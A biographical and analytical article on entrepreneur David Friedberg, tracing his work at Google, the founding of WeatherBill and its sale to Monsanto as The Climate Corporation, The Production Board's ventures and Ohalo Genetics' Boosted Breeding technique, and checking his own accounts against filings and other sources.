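# David Friedberg: Google, The Climate Corporation, Ohalo Genetics and the All-In Podcast

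## Education, early work and Google

David Friedberg is a South African-born American entrepreneur who trained in astrophysics and has spent most of his career building companies in insurance, farming and food. He joined Google in 2004. In 2006 he founded WeatherBill, a seller of weather insurance that later became The Climate Corporation and was bought by the seed company Monsanto in 2013. In 2016 he set up The Production Board, a venture foundry that starts, staffs and funds its own companies and also invests in others. He has co-hosted the All-In podcast since 2020, became full-time chief executive of the plant-breeding company Ohalo Genetics in 2023, and in March 2026 joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), an advisory panel to the US president. The 2016 date for The Production Board is uncertain, because SPACInsider's *TPB Acquisition Corporation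 I*, a profile of a listed company he chaired, lists him as running it from 2015.

Nearly all the information about Friedberg's years before WeatherBill comes from Friedberg himself, in a talk, a letter and some short company-style biographies. Google's stock-market filing and the recollections of a man whose company Google bought provide an outside check on a few of the claims.

### Cape Town, Los Angeles and Berkeley

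Friedberg was born on 6 June 1980 and spent his first years in Cape Town, where his parents made films for the public television station. In 1986 they moved with him and his sister to Los Angeles to try to work in Hollywood. In *Entrepreneurship Gives Life Meaning*, a talk at Stanford University, Friedberg (2011) said that his father had bought one of the first Macintosh computers on sale in South Africa and used it to print a "Go for Gold" sign for his mother's editing room. His parents were often out of work after the move, and he went to school with the children of the film industry but could not afford what they had. He told the students he assumed his parents' risky decision to move had something to do with his own later choices, but said he had never looked into it much.

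In high school, Friedberg started an environmental club, Students H.O.P.E. (Students Healing Our Planet Earth), and was its president. The club went to rallies, cleaned the beach, organized Earth Day events and had its own green T-shirt. These details come from a letter Friedberg wrote to his staff in 2013, when he was trying to persuade them that Monsanto was a fit owner for their company. He offered the club as evidence that he would not take such a partnership lightly. Andrew Tobias (2014) reprinted the whole letter from *The New Yorker* in *Monsanto*, a post on his personal website.

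At 16 he left California for Clarkson University in Potsdam, New York, where he stayed a year. He worked in a pool hall there and played poker with its owner and a local bookmaker. Their game was limit hold'em, which caps the size of each bet, so a player has to collect small advantages over hours or days instead of winning a great deal on one hand, as is possible in no-limit. Friedberg called this "a very painful undergraduate lesson" and built half of his Stanford talk on it, using the term "grinding" for finding out what you don't know about a business, testing it, and repeating the process.

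He then transferred to the University of California, Berkeley, and majored in astrophysics because the biggest unanswered questions he could think of were in cosmology. As a student, he also worked part-time in mathematical modeling at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory. Vator's *David Friedberg, Chief Executive Officer of The Climate Corporation*, a short biography from his years running that company, credits him with leading several projects there as a "mathematical programmer". Speaking at Stanford, he said only that he had done "some work" at the laboratory as an undergraduate. The Stanford account is more plausible for a student working part-time and fits better with what he said he learned there.

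Working in a laboratory taught Friedberg that he did not want to be a scientist. As a child he had imagined Einstein alone in a room with a pencil and paper. He described the laboratory as more like the inside of a sausage factory, where thousands of people made very slow progress towards a theory that somebody might disprove fifty years later. He disliked how long the work took and how little one person could steer it, though he seems to have kept his interest in the scientific questions. He wanted to do something whose results he would live to see. The dot-com boom of 1998 to 2000 was under way an hour's drive south, and he had started reading *The Wall Street Journal* for its profiles of people starting odd companies. Friedberg gave this account ten years later to a room full of would-be founders, so it may well make his decision sound neater than it was.

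Friedberg received his degree in 2001. SPACInsider lists it as a Bachelor of Arts in astrophysics, while some other profiles call it a Bachelor of Science.

### Banking and private equity

The boom was over by the time Friedberg graduated, and he went into investment banking, which he said was the one job everybody agreed was a good one. He worked on technology mergers. Merger bankers advise companies that want to buy another business or sell their own. They work out what the business is worth, find the other party and help negotiate the price.

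In 2001 and 2002, most of that work dealt with the aftermath of the crash. Eleven analysts started in his class, and two years later only Friedberg and one other remained. He worked on about 20 acquisitions, many of them sales by founders who had run out of better options. He heard from the chief executives what had gone wrong, shortly before he started a company himself.

Friedberg then worked in private equity for a shorter time. He looked for investments from which his firm could assemble an online advertising business, which in 2003 meant studying Google. The company was still private and very secretive, but he learned enough to conclude that it had a future. When he heard that it was forming a corporate development team, he went there to use his experience with deals. He had never worked inside an operating company, and he said he wanted to see how one ran.

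Friedberg does not name the bank or the private equity firm in the talk, and Vator covers the whole period in one sentence, so the count of 20 acquisitions comes only from him.

### One of the first 1,000?

Friedberg joined Google in March 2004, aged 23. When the company's investment arm, Google Ventures, invested in WeatherBill in 2011, its managing partner, Bill Maris, called Friedberg and his co-founder Siraj Khaliq "ex-Googlers", according to PE Hub's *WeatherBill Gets $42M From New Investors Khosla, Google Ventures*.

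Profiles often add that he was one of Google's first 1,000 employees. That does not fit the date. Google's *Form S-1*, the document the company filed in April 2004 before selling shares to the public, gives its full-time headcount at several points:

| Date | Full-time employees |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2001 | 284 |
| 31 December 2002 | 682 |
| 31 December 2003 | 1,628 |
| 31 March 2004 | 1,907 |

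Google must have passed 1,000 employees in 2003, probably around the middle of the year. Someone who joined in March 2004 was between the 1,600th and the 1,900th person on the staff, or later if people who had already left are counted. Friedberg could have been among the first 1,000 if he had joined a year earlier, but that is very unlikely given his own account of a degree in 2001, two years at the bank and then private equity. A likely source of the error is his remark at Stanford that Google had "less than 1,000 people there at the time", which was about the period when he was studying the company from outside. It would be safe to describe him as one of the first 2,000 employees.

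The claim that he was a founding member of the corporate development team is better supported. The lawyer David Drummond had been Google's vice president of corporate development since February 2002, and Google had already bought companies in 2003. Friedberg may well have been among the first people hired to do the work full-time under Drummond, but he did not start the function.

### Gmail

Google announced Gmail within weeks of Friedberg's arrival, and he watched as his new employer came to be seen as a villain for the first time. He described this nine years later in the 2013 letter.

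Gmail offered a gigabyte of free storage at a time when, as Friedberg recalled, anything above ten megabytes was expensive. Google planned to pay for it with advertising. Its AdSense software, which analyzed the text of web pages to pick matching advertisements, would do the same with emails and show the advertisements on the right-hand side of the screen. People were furious. They accused Google of reading their mail, and some accused it of storing the mail for the federal government to search. Inside the company, Friedberg wrote, "a silent sadness fell over everyone", because the staff thought they were giving the world something useful. The criticism subsided as pundits came to understand the technology and more people used the service and liked it.

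Friedberg argued more generally that new technology at first looks like magic, a line he borrowed from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. When something people cannot understand arrives on a very large scale, he said, they feel out of control and call it evil, and the charge is accepted as fact once enough people repeat it. He thought Google's motto, "don't be evil", had protected the company many times simply by existing, and that Monsanto should have had one like it.

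This is a reasonable account of how a rumor grows, and the story about federal storage may be a good example. It explains the main complaint less well. In a filing that April, Google warned investors that people had "raised privacy concerns" about Gmail's ability to match advertisements to the content of messages, which is exactly what the software did. A better explanation of the engineering would not have satisfied someone who understood the system perfectly and still didn't want a company's computers going through private messages to sell things. The fading of the protest doesn't show that the protesters had been confused, since people also get used to things they dislike, particularly when they are free.

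The letter's other examples have a similar weakness. Friedberg listed Galileo, Servetus, Mendel and Einstein as targets of public hatred. He chose people who were later vindicated, so the list can't show whether the next unpopular technology deserves its reputation. His advice that staff take their time and read the science for themselves was more useful than the analogy.

### Buying Urchin

Corporate development is the buyer's side of the work Friedberg had done as a banker. The team looks for companies whose products or engineers its employer could use, approaches them, agrees on a price and sees the deal through to signing. Vator describes him as "identifying and leading several of Google's largest acquisitions" but names none of them. Testimony from others connects him with one acquisition, that of Urchin Software, a San Diego company whose program showed website owners where their visitors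 came from and what they did on the site.

Urchin's co-founder Brett Crosby (2008), in *Getting Acquired by Google*, described at Stanford how two men from Google came to the company's booth at a San Jose trade show in August 2004 and asked for a demonstration. Crosby knew that Google had a rival product, which measured how many people bought something after clicking on an advertisement, and asked whether the visitors worked on it. They said no, they only did business development. One of them actually managed the product, and the other was, in Crosby's words, "a corp dev guy". Crosby told them everything, including much that he would have withheld had he known what they were after.

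Crosby did not name the second man in 2008, but Dice's *What It’s Like When Google Buys Your Startup* (2017), based on a later interview with him, identifies the pair as Wesley Chan and David Friedberg. Friedberg was presumably the man from corporate development, since Crosby credits Chan with seeing that Google should be in web analytics.

The first meeting at Google's headquarters followed within a day or so, and Crosby inferred from the seniority of the people in the room that it was about an acquisition. Urchin expected to sign by Christmas, but the deal did not close until 20 April 2005. Google threatened to walk away if word got out. The news leaked, and the journalist John Battelle rang Crosby for comment. Several people at Google wanted to drop the purchase, but Chan and others persuaded them to go ahead. Battelle Media's *Google Acquires Urchin* (2005) carries Google's announcement,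 dated 28 March, which puts the leak about three weeks before the closing, though Crosby remembered it as about ten days. Crosby and his co-founders took half the price in cash and half in stock. According to Dice, they met the post-sale targets, and as a result the stock half alone doubled the deal's value.

Google rebuilt the program as Google Analytics, which Crosby reasonably described as the most widely used product of its kind in the world. Friedberg was therefore present at the start of an important purchase. Google did not disclose the price, so it is unclear whether the purchase was one of its largest. Crosby credits Chan with both the idea and the rescue.

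### AdWords and Larry Page

Friedberg also worked as a business product manager on AdWords, Google's system for selling advertisements beside its search results. Advertising brought in $917 million of Google's $962 million in net revenue in 2003.

An advertiser wrote a short text, chose the search terms that would trigger it, and set the most it would pay for a click. Each search set off an automatic auction. Google explained the pricing to investors with three imaginary advertisers, Pat, Betty and Joe, who bid $1.00, $0.60 and $0.50 on the same term and whose ads attract clicks equally often. Pat gets the top position but pays only $0.61, a cent more than Betty's bid, because the system charges each advertiser the least needed to keep its position. Betty pays $0.51, and Joe, with nobody below him, pays the minimum, which was then five cents. Advertisers could therefore bid what a click was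 worth to them without much fear of overpaying.

Google ranked ads by combining each bid with the rate at which people clicked on the ad, along with other factors it did not specify. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who see the ads, 10 click on Pat's and 30 on Joe's. At their full bids, Pat's ad would earn Google $10 and Joe's $15. Ranking by bid alone would put Pat's ad first, earning Google less money and giving the top spot to the ad users cared about less.

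A product manager decides what such a system should do next and gets the engineers and sales staff to agree. On the business side, that generally means working on prices, rules and the tools that advertisers see. It is unclear which of these Friedberg handled. Vator gives only his job title, and All-In Podcast's *David Friedberg*, the biography on his podcast's website, lists "senior roles in Corporate Development and Product". "Senior" is a generous description, since he left at about 26 and is not among the executive officers in the 2004 filing, which lists Jonathan Rosenberg as head of product management. AdWords used large amounts of data to set a price for each customer without negotiation, and Friedberg said this made him think a computer could also price the risk of bad weather.

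Friedberg first worked with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its president of products, while at Google. Friedberg did not mention Page in the Stanford talk, and neither short biography mentions him, so few details of their work together are available. The relationship lasted, and Page later arranged the first money for The Production Board.

Friedberg started WeatherBill in 2006 while he was still working on AdWords. By his count, Google had more than 10,000 people when he resigned. He said he had learned more there than at any other point in his life, and that he left a lot of stock behind when he had little money of his own.

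## WeatherBill, The Climate Corporation and the sale to Monsanto

Friedberg founded WeatherBill with Siraj Khaliq, a fellow Google employee who became its chief technology officer. The idea came from a bicycle-rental hut on the San Francisco waterfront. Friedberg (2011) recalled in *Recognizing Opportunity in the Rain* that in 2002 he drove past the Bike Hut on his way to his banking job and noticed that it stayed shut whenever it rained. The owner's monthly income depended on the number of wet days. First Round Review's *There's a .00006% Chance of Building a Billion Dollar Company*, a profile from the week after the sale to Monsanto, says he noticed the hut on his drive home from Google. His own version is more likely, since he also said he returned to the idea years later, while working on AdWords.

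He first bought 30 years of records from about 200 weather stations, then wrote a pricing program in R, a free statistics language. A customer might ask for $1,000 for each day in a chosen period when more than a quarter inch of rain fell at Stanford. The program checked how often that had happened, fitted a probability distribution to the record and calculated the average payout. If the period had averaged six such days a year, the expected payout was $6,000, and WeatherBill would charge somewhat more.

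Danny Rimer of the venture capital firm Index Ventures invested $300,000 based on this prototype, and Friedberg quit Google. Most other investors turned him down, including some who invested years later. Friends, many of them newly rich from Google's stock-market listing, supplied about $2 million. Index and another venture firm, NEA, then lent $2 million more. NEA's *By the Numbers* (2013) records that the partners disagreed about the investment, and that Friedberg was late for the first meeting because of rain.

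### How the cover worked

WeatherBill sold parametric weather coverage, contracts that pay a set sum when a weather measurement crosses a stated level, regardless of the buyer's actual loss. A white paper (WeatherBill, 2009) described the system for insurers and other firms that wanted to sell such contracts under their own names.

The buyer chose a weather station, a period and a trigger, such as rainfall above a certain amount or a temperature below freezing, and said how much the contract should pay. WeatherBill's software held a large set of simulated weather for each location, which it updated several times a day as new forecasts came in. It calculated what the contract would pay in each simulation and averaged the results to get the expected cost. A quote usually took less than a second. When the period ended, the software compared the station's readings with the trigger and sent any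 payment automatically, so the buyer didn't have to file a claim or prove a loss.

WeatherBill passed the risk to Nephila Capital, a fund manager with more than $2 billion that specialized in weather and catastrophes. Nephila put cash in trust at the Bank of New York to cover each contract. In late 2007 VentureBeat reported that Nephila carried all the risk and that WeatherBill earned between 1 and 20 percent on its contracts. A stormy season would therefore cost Nephila money without reducing WeatherBill's fees, although Nephila would presumably have left before long if the contracts had been mispriced.

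One customer was Bruno Event Team, which managed golf's BMW Championship in St. Louis in September 2008. It paid $63,000 for four days of cover that would pay up to $750,000 if daily rainfall reached a quarter of an inch. Hurricane Gustav brought more than three inches on the first day and washed out the round. Within five business days, Bruno received $150,000, which was $87,000 more than it had paid. WeatherBill did not say how much the washout cost the organizers, so it is unclear whether the payment covered their losses.

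In another WeatherBill example, Buffalo's airport budgets $100,000 for snow removal, which covers 56 inches of snow. Each further inch costs $5,000. For $2,500, the airport buys a contract that pays $5,000 for every inch above 56. In a 70-inch winter, the extra 14 inches cost $70,000 to clear and the contract pays that amount, so the airport spends $102,500 in all. It would spend the same in a 90-inch winter. The contract's price is unrealistic, however. A $2,500 premium would cover only half an inch of excess snow in an average year, and Buffalo usually gets far more than 56 inches, so a real contract on these terms would have cost many times as much.

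### Basis risk

The Buffalo contract matches the airport's costs exactly because WeatherBill made up both, but real contracts fit less well. Thomas Cook's Canadian travel business sold a WeatherBill product for $39.95 that refunded a whole vacation if at least half an inch of rain fell at the destination's airport on at least half the days. A couple could get nothing after a week of rain at a beach 20 miles away if the airport stayed dry, or a full refund after a sunny week if the rain fell only at the airport. The risk that a payout won't match the actual loss is called basis risk.

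The buyer bears this risk because a parametric seller promises only to pay according to a reading, even if the customer's loss is larger. An ordinary insurer promises to cover the loss itself, so it has to send someone to measure the damage, and it owes the money even if the damage happened in an unexpected way. WeatherBill listed a smaller margin for basis risk among the savings its contracts offered to insurers. The saving was real, but it came from moving the risk to the customer. In return, the customer got fast payment and no arguments with an adjuster. The seller could also charge less for the danger of cheating, since a policyholder can neglect a crop but can't control the rainfall at a government weather station.

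The worst part of the problem was the distance between customers and weather stations. WeatherBill launched with 200 stations and soon had 400. If spread evenly over the 48 contiguous states, 400 stations would be one for every 7,800 square miles. Friedberg said customers did not care about rainfall 150 miles away, and that this was a big reason many weren't buying.

### The turn to farming

WeatherBill opened its website to the public in January 2007, and by Friedberg's account nobody bought anything. He had expected lemonade stand owners to buy contracts with their credit cards, but the law would have barred most of them. WeatherBill wrote its early contracts as derivatives, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulated, and Friedberg told VentureBeat that buyers had to have a net worth of more than $1 million. That rule probably also excluded the owner of the Bike Hut, the shop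 that had inspired the product.

The team began cold-calling construction companies, citrus growers, travel agencies and ski resorts. It sold about $2 million of cover in the first year, but nearly every customer needed a separate analysis of how weather affected the business. The team also found that ski resorts could make their own snow. WeatherBill had some good customers, including the US Open tennis tournament, but no single market where it could sell the same thing repeatedly. Friedberg had told VentureBeat that the company was cash-flow positive, but by 2009 its cash was running down, and he staked the business on selling to farmers.

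To do that, WeatherBill replaced its stations with a grid of 14,000 locations and learned to write insurance, because farmers would not buy a derivative. State regulators are used to policies under which an adjuster inspects the farm, and WeatherBill had to get approval in 51 jurisdictions for a policy without an adjuster. It also needed a credit rating and reinsurers to back the policies.

The result was Total Weather Insurance, which WeatherBill announced in November 2010 and sold for corn and soybeans. It was meant to cover losses too small to trigger federal crop insurance. If a farmer normally harvests 180 bushels of corn an acre and has federal cover for 75 percent of that, the federal policy pays nothing until the harvest falls below 135 bushels, so the farmer bears the loss of the first 45. Insurance Journal's *The Climate Corp. Introduces Total Weather Insurance 2012* (2011) describes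 software that used a grower's crop, location and soil to work out which weather would hurt the yield, and set the payout triggers to match.

The Climate Corporation (2011), as WeatherBill was by then called, advertised more than 800,000 rainfall grids for the 2012 season. According to Farm Progress' *Climate Corporation offers precise weather insurance coverage*, farmers could choose a square two and a half miles across, whereas the previous version went by county. This removed most of the basis risk that came from distance. Some basis risk remained because insects and disease also destroy crops, and because the software's estimate of how a dry July affects a given field could be wrong.

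In October 2011 Friedberg said that more than half of the farmers offered the product bought it, at $40 an acre, and that the Midwest's 160 million acres of corn and soybeans made a market of $6 billion a year. He put revenue in the tens of millions of dollars per quarter. Two years later Monsanto's chief executive, Hugh Grant, told analysts that Climate's revenue was "still small" and that its first products would be on about a million acres that year. At $40 an acre, that would bring in $40 million a year, under 1 percent of Friedberg's market, and much of any premium goes to whoever carries the risk. Friedberg's quarterly figure may have been for a busy selling season, but the product was clearly far from one "that every farmer wanted to buy".

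Investors kept paying for the growth:

| Date | Amount | Main backers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to early 2007 | about $4.3 million | Index Ventures, NEA, friends of Friedberg |
| Late 2007 | $12.5 million | NEA and Index, with Allen & Company and Atomico |
| February 2011 | $42 million | Khosla Ventures and Google Ventures, with earlier investors |
| June 2012 | $50 million | Founders Fund, with earlier investors and Glynn Capital |

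The company took its new name in October 2011. Former senator Byron Dorgan, a longtime advocate for family farms, joined the board at the same time, according to Insurance Journal's *North Dakota’s Dorgan Joins Board of The Climate Corporation* (2011). By 2013 the company was moving into digital agronomy, which uses weather, soil and field data to advise farmers on planting, fertilizer and harvest. The move made sense because a model that can estimate how much a dry spell will reduce a cornfield's yield can also help the farmer respond. Farmers could also use the advice every year, whereas insurance pays only in bad years.

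### The price, and what Monsanto wanted

On 2 October 2013 Monsanto announced it would buy The Climate Corporation for about $930 million in cash. The same day, Tsotsis (2013), in *Monsanto Acquires Weather Big Data Company Climate Corporation For Around $1.1B*, cited investors who put the price higher and said part of the money would go to employees over time to keep them at the company.

The lower figure is the purchase price. Monsanto's *Form 10-K* (2014), its annual report to US regulators, valued the acquisition at $932 million and the cash paid at $917 million, after subtracting $15 million that Climate already held. Companies normally record pay for future work as an expense in the years when people do the work, so neither number would include it. This fits Monsanto's *Q4 2013 Earnings Conference Call* (2013), in which the finance chief, Pierre Courduroux, told analysts that employee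 retention programs were one of several costs that would reduce the next year's profit.

The two published prices differ by about $170 million, an amount Monsanto never confirmed. Courduroux expected the acquisition to cost 14 cents a share in the first year, or roughly $75 million after tax. About a third of that was amortization. The remaining $50 million had to cover retention pay, interest and Climate's operating losses, so a $170 million retention plan would have had to run for several years. The safest description of the deal is "about $930 million, plus retention pay."

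Monsanto recorded $783 million of the price as goodwill, the part that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. It was mostly paying for what it hoped to do with the company. Monsanto already sold a service called FieldScripts, which sent instructions to an iPad in the tractor cab for how densely the planter should sow each part of a field. About 160 farms had tried it on 40,000 acres that year. Grant said early results suggested a gain of five to ten bushels an acre, and planned to charge $10 an acre in 2014. He wanted to use Climate's weather data and programmers to improve FieldScripts and extend it to many of the 40 or so decisions a farmer makes on each field in a year. He also wanted customers who did not plant Monsanto's seed. The company's seeds and traits were relevant to about 400 million acres worldwide, and he thought an advisory service could reach a billion.

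Friedberg gave a less flattering account of FieldScripts ten years later. In Burwood-Taylor's *10 years on from Climate Corp's $1bn acquisition, David Friedberg reflects*, he said it "wasn't working very well" and that Monsanto first approached him about a partnership. They discussed an investment, and he asked for Monsanto's field trial data, which showed what each of its seeds had yielded, where and when. Climate could match those records with the weather to improve its models. Monsanto replied that it would need to own the whole company if it was going to hand over the data.

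### The letter to employees

When Friedberg told his father about the sale, his father replied, "Monsanto?! The most evil company in the world?!" Friedberg was hurt, but he sent his father articles, talked to him at length about genetically modified crops, and eventually won him over. His employees were hearing the same thing from relatives and recruiters, so he wrote them the long letter that Tobias later reprinted.

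In the letter he argued that people had misjudged Monsanto. He wrote that the company's worst reputation came from an old chemical business that now belonged to Pfizer, and that the new Monsanto was a group of seed companies that had kept the name to avoid spending $40 million on a new brand. He had read the science on genetically modified seed and found the technology safe. He considered much of the other conduct that critics objected to normal for a company of that size, and wrote that Google sued more of its customers each year than Monsanto did and spent three times as much on federal lobbying. He also wrote that farm groups had drafted the law that opponents called the "Monsanto Protection Act". He compared the hostility to the protests against Gmail, in which he said people had also called a big new technology evil before they understood it.

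The critics were not persuaded. Salon pointed out that *Mother Jones* had put the purchase first in a list of ways Monsanto wanted to profit from climate change. The Greenhorns, a young farmers' group, used the heading "worst cynicism this week" when they reposted the *New Yorker* article containing the letter. Friedberg himself listed the main charges: that Monsanto poisoned the food supply, ruined land, drove farmers out of business and encouraged monoculture, the growing of one crop over huge areas.

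He came closest to answering a charge when he discussed the company's history. Monsanto's annual report confirms that the modern company dates from 2000 and took over only the old company's agricultural business. But his description of it as "a conglomerate of seed companies" left out Roundup, the weedkiller that many of the critics objected to most. Roundup was part of the business the new company took over, and in 2014 herbicides still made up one of Monsanto's two divisions.

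His conclusion on food safety was the mainstream scientific one, and he urged his staff to study the science for themselves, but he gave them little help. He praised a blogger who had published a spoof article about the dangers of kale to teach readers to follow the citations, yet he gave no citations himself. He responded to criticism of Monsanto's lawsuits only by comparing the company with Google. Farmers objected to being sued for saving seed from one harvest to plant the next, and the number of customers Google sues has no bearing on whether that is fair. He did not address monoculture, farmers going out of business, or the conflict of interest that the sale created, since a service that advised farmers on planting would now belong to a company that sold them seed and weedkiller.

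Friedberg also had a lot of money at stake and needed to keep his staff. Both are good reasons to want more evidence than he offered, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

### Independence, and what followed

In the letter, Friedberg promised that Climate would stay an independently run business with its own culture and policies, and that everyone would keep the same job. "We are not going to be 'integrated' into Monsanto," he wrote, and he specifically ruled out forced integration into FieldScripts. He had a seat on Monsanto's executive committee, which he said would help him lobby for money and data.

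Monsanto had told its investors something different on the day of the announcement. Grant said the company would first build on FieldScripts with Climate's data, and he called Climate's team "the engine room for our algorithm developments". Friedberg had allowed for some joint work, writing that Climate might choose to propose partnerships with other parts of Monsanto. Still, it is hard to see how his staff could have turned down a project that their only shareholder had given as a main reason for buying them.

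Other parts of the promise held up better. Climate kept its name and its San Francisco base, and received the promised money. Gillam reported in *Monsanto reports smaller loss, forecasts profit below estimates* that Monsanto planned to spend $350 million on Climate and other new units in its 2015 financial year. Spending on that scale also suggests that Courduroux was optimistic in saying Climate might add to profits within two years.

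Friedberg, who had told employees that his job was to keep the culture intact, moved to an advisory role in 2016, less than three years after the sale. He later ran his own plant-breeding company. In August 2016, Fortune's *Monsanto's Climate Corp to Expand Digital Farming Platform* (2016) reported that Climate would let outside developers build on its software, by then called Climate FieldView. Grant called it "the Amazon of agriculture". Monsanto (2017) told shareholders that FieldView had reached 35 million paid acres and was expanding in Brazil, Europe and Canada. That was far more than the million acres of 2013, although a paid acre of software may bring in much less revenue than an insured one.

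By then Monsanto had agreed to sell itself to the German company Bayer. Bayer named Climate's platform among the benefits when it announced the deal, which it completed in 2018 for $63 billion. Any promise Monsanto had made about Climate's independence now depended on Bayer, which had not made it. Burwood-Taylor called the takeover "less than successful" in 2023, but that judgment covered all of Monsanto, of which FieldView was a small part. The figure of 35 million acres dates from before Bayer took over, so it can't be used to judge whether the software was thriving in 2025 and 2026 or whether it has ever earned back what Monsanto paid for it.

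## The Production Board and Ohalo Genetics

In 2016, the year he moved to an advisory role at Monsanto, Friedberg began talking to Larry Page about starting companies in food, farming, life sciences and carbon reduction. Page agreed to finance a holding company through Alphabet, Google's parent, and Friedberg founded The Production Board to run it.

A venture foundry like The Production Board starts a company by choosing a problem, finding a scientist to work on it, putting in the first money and lending the new company recruiters and finance staff from a central team. It usually owns more of each company than an ordinary venture capital firm does, and loses more when one fails.

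In July 2021 Friedberg announced that The Production Board had raised $300 million. The investors were Alphabet, Baillie Gifford, BlackRock, Koch Disruptive Technologies, Morgan Stanley's Counterpoint Global and Allen & Company, which had also backed WeatherBill.

### Mixed results

Friedberg already had other ventures outside Climate. In 2011 he founded Metromile, which sold car insurance by the mile so that people who drove little paid less. It went public through a SPAC in 2021, and the insurer Lemonade bought it the next year for much less than its value at the listing. In 2014 he bought NorQuin, a Canadian quinoa supplier that Above Food acquired in 2022. He also backed Eatsa, a restaurant chain where customers ordered quinoa bowls on a screen and collected them from glass-fronted cubbies. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019 and became a restaurant software company.

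The Production Board's own companies have done no better on average. Cana Technology designed a countertop machine to make many different drinks from a small set of flavor cartridges. It closed in May 2023 after failing to raise more money, and its assets were sold to help repay creditors.

Lavoro, a Brazilian company that sells seed, fertilizer and pesticides to farmers, was a much larger deal. In 2021 The Production Board had set up a SPAC that agreed in September 2022 to merge with Lavoro at a valuation of $1.2 billion. The companies expected the deal to bring in $225 million, unless the SPAC's shareholders asked for their money back. The Production Board committed $100 million of that, equal to a third of what it had raised in 2021. Lavoro began trading on Nasdaq after the merger closed in February 2023. By June 2025 its shares had lost most of their value, and its Brazilian business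 was asking a court to approve a restructuring of its debts to suppliers.

Other companies continued to raise money. Culture Biosciences, which grows cells and microbes in automated tanks for other firms, raised $80 million in 2021. Triplebar, which screens large numbers of biological designs to find ones that make useful proteins, raised $20 million in October 2023.

Friedberg's answer to this sort of tally is that in every industry one company returns enormous sums while thousands lose money, and "what matters is that one company," as he told the trade publication AgTechNavigator in March 2025. Venture returns do tend to follow that pattern, but the argument would excuse almost any number of failures, so it depends heavily on the company he thinks will be the exception. He said he was making no new investments and was giving all his time to Ohalo.

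### How Ohalo began

After reading a *New Yorker* article about strawberry breeding at the berry company Driscoll's, Friedberg contacted Jud Ward, a molecular biologist who had worked there. They talked again in early 2019 and set up Ohalo Genetics inside The Production Board late that summer, with Ward as chief technology officer. Friedberg became full-time chief executive in November 2023. According to AgFunderNews' *Armed with $100m in funding, Dave Friedberg unveils ‘boosted breeding’ tech*, Ohalo had by then or soon afterwards raised "a little over $100 million" from unnamed investors.

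In May 2024 Friedberg unveiled Boosted Breeding on his podcast. Ohalo had spent nearly five years and more than $50 million on the research behind it, according to AgTechNavigator's *The yield gains are insane* (2024).

### How Boosted Breeding works

Many plants have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. They make gametes through meiosis. A cell first copies every chromosome, and the two copies stay joined. The matching chromosomes from the two sets then pair up and swap stretches of DNA, which is called recombination. The cell divides once to separate the pairs and again to separate the copies. Each of the four resulting cells has a single set of chromosomes that mixes DNA from both parents.

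Ohalo makes meiosis behave like mitosis, the simpler division by which a plant grows. Geneticists call the technique "mitosis instead of meiosis", or MiMe. Ohalo's public explanation, *Boosted Breeding*, credits "several novel proteins and techniques" without naming them, but one of the company's patent applications describes disabling three genes, SPO11-1, REC8 and TAM. Hung (2026), in *Photocopying the genetic lottery*, compares SPO11-1 to scissors and REC8 to glue.

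SPO11-1 makes the DNA cuts that begin the swapping, so without it the chromosomes do not recombine. REC8 normally holds the two copies of each chromosome together through the first division. Without it, they separate during that division, one into each new cell. TAM is needed for the second division, so cells without it divide only once. A plant lacking all three produces gametes that each contain its whole genome, unshuffled.

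When two such gametes meet, the offspring receives all the chromosomes of both parents. It is polyploid, with four sets of chromosomes where each parent had two. An ordinary tomato has 24 chromosomes and passes on 12. The Max Planck Society's *Mitosis instead of Meiosis* describes academic work on the same technique, in which an edited tomato passes on all 24 and a cross between two edited plants has 48.

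Suppose each parent has one good and one poor copy of each of 10 genes, and that offspring inherit the genes independently. An ordinary gamete has a one-in-two chance of getting the good copy of any one gene, so one gamete in 1,024 gets all 10. Offspring receive all 20 good copies only if both parents supply such a gamete, which happens about once in a million (2^20) offspring. A breeder growing 10,000 seedlings a year could expect to wait about a century for one, whereas every seed from the edited cross has all 20 good copies.

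The example makes the method look better than it is. Friedberg told AgFunderNews that "we're 100% going to get them all", but every boosted plant also inherits all 20 poor copies. It has two good and two poor copies of each gene, while the one-in-a-million ordinary plant has only good ones. A breeder also may not need all 20 good copies. If one good copy is enough to produce a trait, an ordinary seedling has a three-in-four chance of showing it, and about one seedling in 18 will show all 10 traits.

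The choice of parents matters even more than usual because the offspring are all alike, so the breeder cannot grow thousands and keep the best. Ohalo still has to improve the parents first through ordinary breeding, which shuffles their genes. Friedberg said statistical models can help by predicting which of hundreds of thousands or millions of possible pairs to cross.

Breeders also cannot keep boosting forever. Crossing two plants with four chromosome sets this way would give a plant with eight, and crossing two of those would give one with sixteen. Asked about downsides, Friedberg first said there were none, then added that yields start to fall beyond a certain number of sets, which varies by species. This could matter for strawberries, which already have eight sets, because a boosted cross between two ordinary plants would have sixteen.

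### Potatoes from seed

Potato plants produce seeds in small green fruits that resemble tomatoes. Farmers rarely plant the seeds because each one is genetically different, and a field of them would give potatoes of different sizes that ripened at different times. Instead, they plant pieces of tuber, which are clones of the parent plant, so the new crop matches the old one.

Tubers are clumsy to plant because they are heavy, they rot, and they can carry disease from one season to the next. According to the Dutch breeding company Solynta, in Potato Business' *Solynta Announces Grant of New Patent for Hybrid True Potato Seed Development*, planting a hectare takes 2,500 kilograms of tubers or 25 grams of seed. One plant yields about 10 seed tubers a season, or 5,000 seeds, so a new variety grown from tubers needs four seasons to pass the number that seed reaches in one. Solynta sells seed and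 so has an interest in these figures, but the advantage would still be large if they were somewhat off.

Boosted Breeding removes the reason for planting tubers. The mother's gametes are all identical, and so are the father's, so every seed from the cross should be identical too. Farmers would be able to plant seed and get a crop as uniform as one grown from clones. Friedberg says the potato industry spends more than 20 percent of its revenue on replanting.

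He has also said repeatedly that nobody has done this before, for example in AgFunderNews' *Ohalo CEO Dave Friedberg on ‘boosted’ breeding* in March 2025. In July 2026 Ohalo was still advertising "the world's first true potato seed". This is wrong, because Solynta registered a hybrid variety grown from true seed in the Netherlands in June 2026, according to PotatoPro's *News on Potato Varieties and Seed*, and had been developing the approach for years. Solynta inbreeds each parent until its two sets of chromosomes are nearly identical. Shuffling them then changes little, so each parent's gametes are nearly the same and the hybrid seed is uniform. Ohalo can skip the inbreeding, which is slow and tends to weaken potatoes, and its plants can combine four different sets of chromosomes instead of two. Those would be advantages if the plants perform well.

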